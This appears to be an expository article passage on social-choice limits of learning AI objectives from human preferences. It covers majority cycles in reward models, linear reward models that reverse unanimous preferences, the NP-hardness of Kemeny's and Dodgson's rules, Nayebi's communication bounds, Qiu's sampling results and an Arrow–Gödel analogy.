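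Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem if the result is a complete ranking. An AI system that affects who will be born would therefore have to either accept one of these implications or leave some populations unranked. Eckersley prefers the second option because people disagree too much about which implication to accept.

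## What limits remain when voters and options are finite?

With a fixed, finite set of people and options, a program can carry out any voting rule by looking up the result in a table. Aggregation can still go wrong for reasons other than uncomputability. Majority preferences may be inconsistent, a trained reward model may contradict something everybody agrees on, and finding a good answer may take more time, messages or data than anyone has. Developers can reduce most of these problems with better methods or more resources.

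### How often do majorities form a cycle?

No reward model can match majority preferences that form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that a reward model can match them whenever there are no cycles or ties. In that case, scoring each response by the number of others it beats matches every majority preference.

With three responses, cycles are fairly rare. In a simulation for the same paper, with the share of people holding each ranking chosen at random, about 6 percent of populations had a cycle.

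With more responses, cycles become hard to avoid. Suppose three annotators each rank 300 responses at random. Any given three responses form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in 18. The 300 responses divide into 100 groups of three, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 percent.

The paper proves that the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows, even if some responses are more popular than others. In its model, each response has a weight, and an annotator picks a favorite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next best from those left in the same way, and so on. The weights have to stay between fixed limits, so even the worst response has a reasonable chance of beating the best, which is unrealistic when annotators compare a correct answer with gibberish.

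This theorem is about a growing number of responses, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites it as if it were about a growing number of annotators. If the weights differ, adding annotators tends to remove cycles in this model, because the majority between any two responses becomes almost certain to favor the one with the larger weight.

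A cycle also does little harm if it involves only responses that nobody needs to choose. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle, but majorities of 51 to 53 percent prefer a fourth response to each of them. Under the random model, though, such an overall winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the chance that one exists.

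### Do richer features help?

In a reward model, a language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and a small final component turns the features into a score. Dong and colleagues study how the choice of features affects the reward model's excess error, meaning how far its predictions of annotators' choices fall short of the best possible predictions.

They show that this error has exactly two parts. The first arises when the features make different responses look the same, and the second when no set of scores fits the differences the features do show. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles.

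In their example, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The features are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. A model that uses only the first feature must score A and C equally, since both have the value 1, even though most people prefer C. A model that uses both features can score all three differently, but no scores can reproduce the cycle.

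Dong and colleagues conclude that features can be too rich as well as too coarse, and in their experiments an intermediate number often gave the smallest total error. Their example supports a weaker conclusion, because the total error is the same with either set of features. In both cases, the model does best by scoring all three responses equally and predicting an even split every time.

Adding features can't raise the lowest achievable error, because the final component can ignore them. If the total error rises in an experiment, the cause must be something else, such as limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the final component.

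### Scoring a response below one that everybody likes less

The usual training method respects unanimous preferences when the reward model can give every response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail for a *linear* reward model, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. Even with the best possible weights, a linear model can rank one response below another when every annotator prefers the first.

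*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example that shows why. In the version below, all annotators agree, and their score for a response is half its first feature plus its second. The training method takes as input which response they prefer in each pair and searches for the weights that best predict these choices. The squares of the two weights can add up to at most 1.

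| Response | Features | Annotators' score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Everyone prefers C to B, but the trained model scores B higher. Training penalizes wrong predictions and also correct ones made with little confidence. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly in its first feature, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature makes the model confident about both comparisons. B and C have almost the same features, so ranking them wrongly adds little to the penalty. The learned weights have a total penalty of 1.34, while any weights that rank C above B have a penalty of at least 1.49.

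Without the limit on the weights, training could keep the annotators' own ratio between the weights and make both very large, which would predict all three choices correctly and confidently. Disagreement among annotators has a similar effect to the limit, because a confident prediction about a disputed pair incurs a large loss whenever someone chooses the other response.

In the original example of Ge and colleagues, a majority of annotators score responses by adding the two features, while a minority just want the first feature to be low. The two groups therefore rank the responses (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders. By symmetry, the best compromise makes the gap between the first two scores equal to the gap between the last two. The first two responses differ by one unit of the first feature, and the last two by one unit of each, so the gaps can be equal only if the second feature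 has no weight.

We now add a nearly identical copy of each response. The copy of (0, 0) loses a small amount of the first feature and gains a slightly larger amount of the second. Both groups prefer the copy to the original, but the model gives the second feature almost no weight, so it ranks the copy lower.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can also occur with more flexible models. The score can be a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two up, given a suitable limit on the network's parameters. For degree 3, their construction needs only 14 responses and three voters. They arrange the responses so that the best scores all lie on a straight slope, with enough points that no other polynomial of that degree fits them. One more response, right next to an existing one, is better by every voter's standards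 but lies slightly further down the slope, so it scores lower.

This failure may matter little with thousands of annotators, because hardly any preference is unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model compares responses by rules such as being helpful or harmless. A model trained this way could favor a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

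### Ways to avoid the failure

This result differs from Arrow's theorem because the failure comes from the training method. Ge and colleagues also give a rule that produces linear scores and always respects unanimous preferences, as long as each annotator's preferences are linear in the features. The rule fills the ranking from the top. At each step it considers only the responses it can place next without contradicting a unanimous preference or making the ranking impossible for a linear model, and it picks the one that wins the most majority contests.

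Changing the training data may also help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, the usual method respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and are spread evenly over all directions in the feature space. The example in the table is far from meeting these conditions, because A differs from the other responses much more than they differ from each other. Even with data that meets them, the model can contradict majority preferences that contain no cycle.

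Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption that annotators' preferences are linear. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear model can never rank the middle one first. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore let each response have its own small correction, and look for the smallest corrections that respect all unanimous preferences and the majority preferences that their method for breaking cycles keeps.

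A new response has no correction, so only the linear part of the score is useful after training. One version of the method therefore also penalizes mistakes made by the linear part alone. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on rankings from the Habermas Machine experiment, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. On 500 of these topics, the usual linear model reversed 2.24 percent of unanimous preferences, and the new one reversed 0.44 percent. Among all the preferences the method tries to respect, the share reversed fell from 17.51 to 1.39 percent.

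The failure therefore occurs in real data, though not often. But these percentages describe the same rankings the models were fitted to, and a model with 768 features for 2,000 statements can easily fit quirks of the data. They don't show that the new method would do better on new statements.

### Voting rules that take too long

Some voting rules are easy to state and program but very slow to run. *Kemeny's rule* picks the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings, counting one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair of options differently. *Dodgson's rule* picks the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighboring options on voters' ballots to beat every other option by a majority.

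John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding the winner under either rule is *NP-hard*. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found one. "Fast" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

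Kemeny's rule is hard to compute because majority preferences can form cycles. If there are no cycles, the rule follows every majority. If there is one cycle, it overrules the narrowest majority, as the ranked pairs method does. With many options, cycles can overlap, and overruling one majority may break several of them at once. Overruling the narrowest majority in each cycle may therefore not minimize the total disagreement with voters' pairwise preferences.

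Twenty options can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. A better method than checking every ranking is to build one from the top, storing the best order for each set of options that could fill the top places. There are only about a million such sets for 20 options, so finding the best ranking is easy. But each extra option doubles the number of sets, and 100 options have more than 10³⁰.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and it needn't stop anyone from using a similar rule. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a method that orders the options by how many others beat them. It overrules at most five times the minimum number of majorities, and it takes time proportional to the square of the number of options. The Borda count is also fast. Since there is no agreement that Kemeny's rule is the right one, a developer loses little by choosing a faster rule. Kemeny's rule could also be computed exactly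 given unlimited time, whereas an uncomputable rule could not.

### How many messages does agreement take?

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how much people and AI systems would have to communicate before they agreed. In this model, N agents consider M tasks. Each task has a finite set of possible states of the world and an objective that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and beliefs, and they take turns sending messages about what they expect. They agree when their estimates of every objective are within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ.

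If D is the largest number of states for any task, Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents can reach agreement after a number of messages proportional to at most

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For one human, one AI system and one task, this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²). Scott Aaronson had earlier shown that two agents who start with the same *prior*, meaning the same beliefs before they receive any information, need a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. The D term therefore comes from starting with different beliefs, and it can be enormous. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are about 10³⁰ states. Doubling the number of agents also multiplies the second term by 128.

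An upper bound alone leaves open the possibility that a better method needs far fewer messages. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, and concludes that no method can avoid extensive communication when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. If the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, agreement is still possible but takes exponentially longer.

These limits apply to a process that ends after finitely many steps, and they concern a different kind of disagreement from Arrow's. Nayebi's agents need to agree on how well a situation meets a given objective, and they can do this by talking because they learn from each other's information. Voters who want different things may still want them after sharing everything they know. The model also lets any combination of facts form a separate state, whereas people usually reach agreement by discussing the few facts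 that matter.

### Learning about a population from a sample

In Qiu's sampling model, each observation is one random person's opinion on one random issue, with important issues drawn more often. The AI system must then choose a *policy*, a combination of positions on all the issues, from those available to it.

For yes-or-no issues, Qiu measures a policy by how often it agrees with a random person on a random issue. A policy may match a sample of people's answers well by luck, and this is more likely when the available policies are more varied. The *VC dimension* measures this variety as the largest number of issues on which the available policies include every possible combination of answers. A system that can take any position on each of 1,000 issues has a VC dimension of 1,000, while one that must choose among 1,024 fixed policies has a VC dimension of at most 10.

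If V is the VC dimension, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample gives every policy's rate of agreement to within ε, as long as the number of observations is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log 1/ε + log 1/δ),

where c is a constant. Halving the permitted error therefore takes slightly more than four times as many observations. The policy that agrees best with the sample is then within 2ε of the best one for the population, because the sample may overrate the chosen policy by ε and underrate the best one by ε.

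Qiu's first version of Arrow's theorem applies when issues have three or more possible outcomes and every combination of rankings is available. Under those conditions, no rule based on samples can satisfy probabilistic versions of Unanimity and Independence together with a convergence condition, which seems to replace the ban on dictators. A rule that copied the first person in the sample would respect unanimous preferences and treat each pair of outcomes separately, but its answer would depend on who that person was, however large the sample.

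Qiu's second impossibility theorem covers systems that can't choose every combination of rankings. For these systems, the conflict depends on whether the available policies allow a certain kind of cycle on at least one issue. Limiting a system's options may therefore avoid the conflict, but someone has to decide which options to remove.

Both results assume that the sample comes from the population in question. If developers hire annotators from only a few countries, a larger sample estimates preferences in those countries more accurately but doesn't correct for leaving out the rest of the population.

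### What comparisons can't reveal

Pairwise comparisons leave out some information no matter how many are collected. Halpern and colleagues explain that people's choices between two responses may not show which one gives them more total benefit, even if the usual statistical model of those choices is correct.

Suppose one person in ten strongly prefers X to Y and picks it 95 percent of the time, while the others slightly prefer Y and pick X 45 percent of the time. Overall, people pick X exactly half the time. In the usual model, the strong preference is about 15 times as large as the weak one, so X gives more total benefit. In a second population with X and Y swapped, choices also split evenly, but Y gives more total benefit. A developer who sees only the overall percentages can't tell the two populations apart.

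Halpern and colleagues also report that, for any rule that learns from one comparison per annotator, there are populations in which the best response gives several times as much benefit as the rule's choice. This ratio grows as people's choices respond more sharply to differences in benefit. Maximal lotteries have nearly the best possible guarantee. Collecting more single comparisons doesn't remove the ambiguity, but asking each annotator for two can, under some assumptions, reveal enough about the different types of people to do so.

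### Is Arrow's theorem a kind of incompleteness theorem?

Livson and Prokopenko call the finite version of Arrow's theorem a form of "incomputability" by analogy with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, not in Turing's sense of the word.

Gödel gave every statement of arithmetic a code number. In one version of the code, the statement 0 = 0 has the number 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000. Since statements of arithmetic are about numbers, some of them are indirectly about other statements. One is equivalent to the claim that it itself has no proof. Livson and Prokopenko treat an election as a similar code, with the ballots as the statement and the social ranking as its code number. In their framework, a property of the ballots is computable if one can recover it from the social ranking alone.

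Unlike a Gödel number, which identifies its statement exactly, an election result loses most of the information in the ballots. Livson and Prokopenko treat all the cycles that an Arrovian rule without a dictator would produce as the same contradictory result, and show that two completely conflicting profiles can both lead to it.

Under majority voting, Condorcet's three ballots produce a cycle, and so do the same ballots with every ranking reversed. Someone who knows only that there was a cycle can't tell which set of ballots produced it.

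A program that runs the election avoids this difficulty because it can read the ballots. It compares each pair of options, finds the cycle and stops.

The analogy does reveal a real similarity. Gödel's proof depends on a *fixed point*, a sentence that is equivalent to a statement about its own code number. Livson and Prokopenko show that a dictator is also a fixed point in their framework, because combining the dictator's ranking with the election result, in a way they define, gives back the dictator's ranking. But the two fixed points have opposite effects, since Gödel's produces the sentence that can't be proved and a dictator prevents the contradictory result. A November 2025 version of the paper has a more cautious title, beginning "Comparing and Contrasting", and concludes that the overlap is significant without equating the two theorems.
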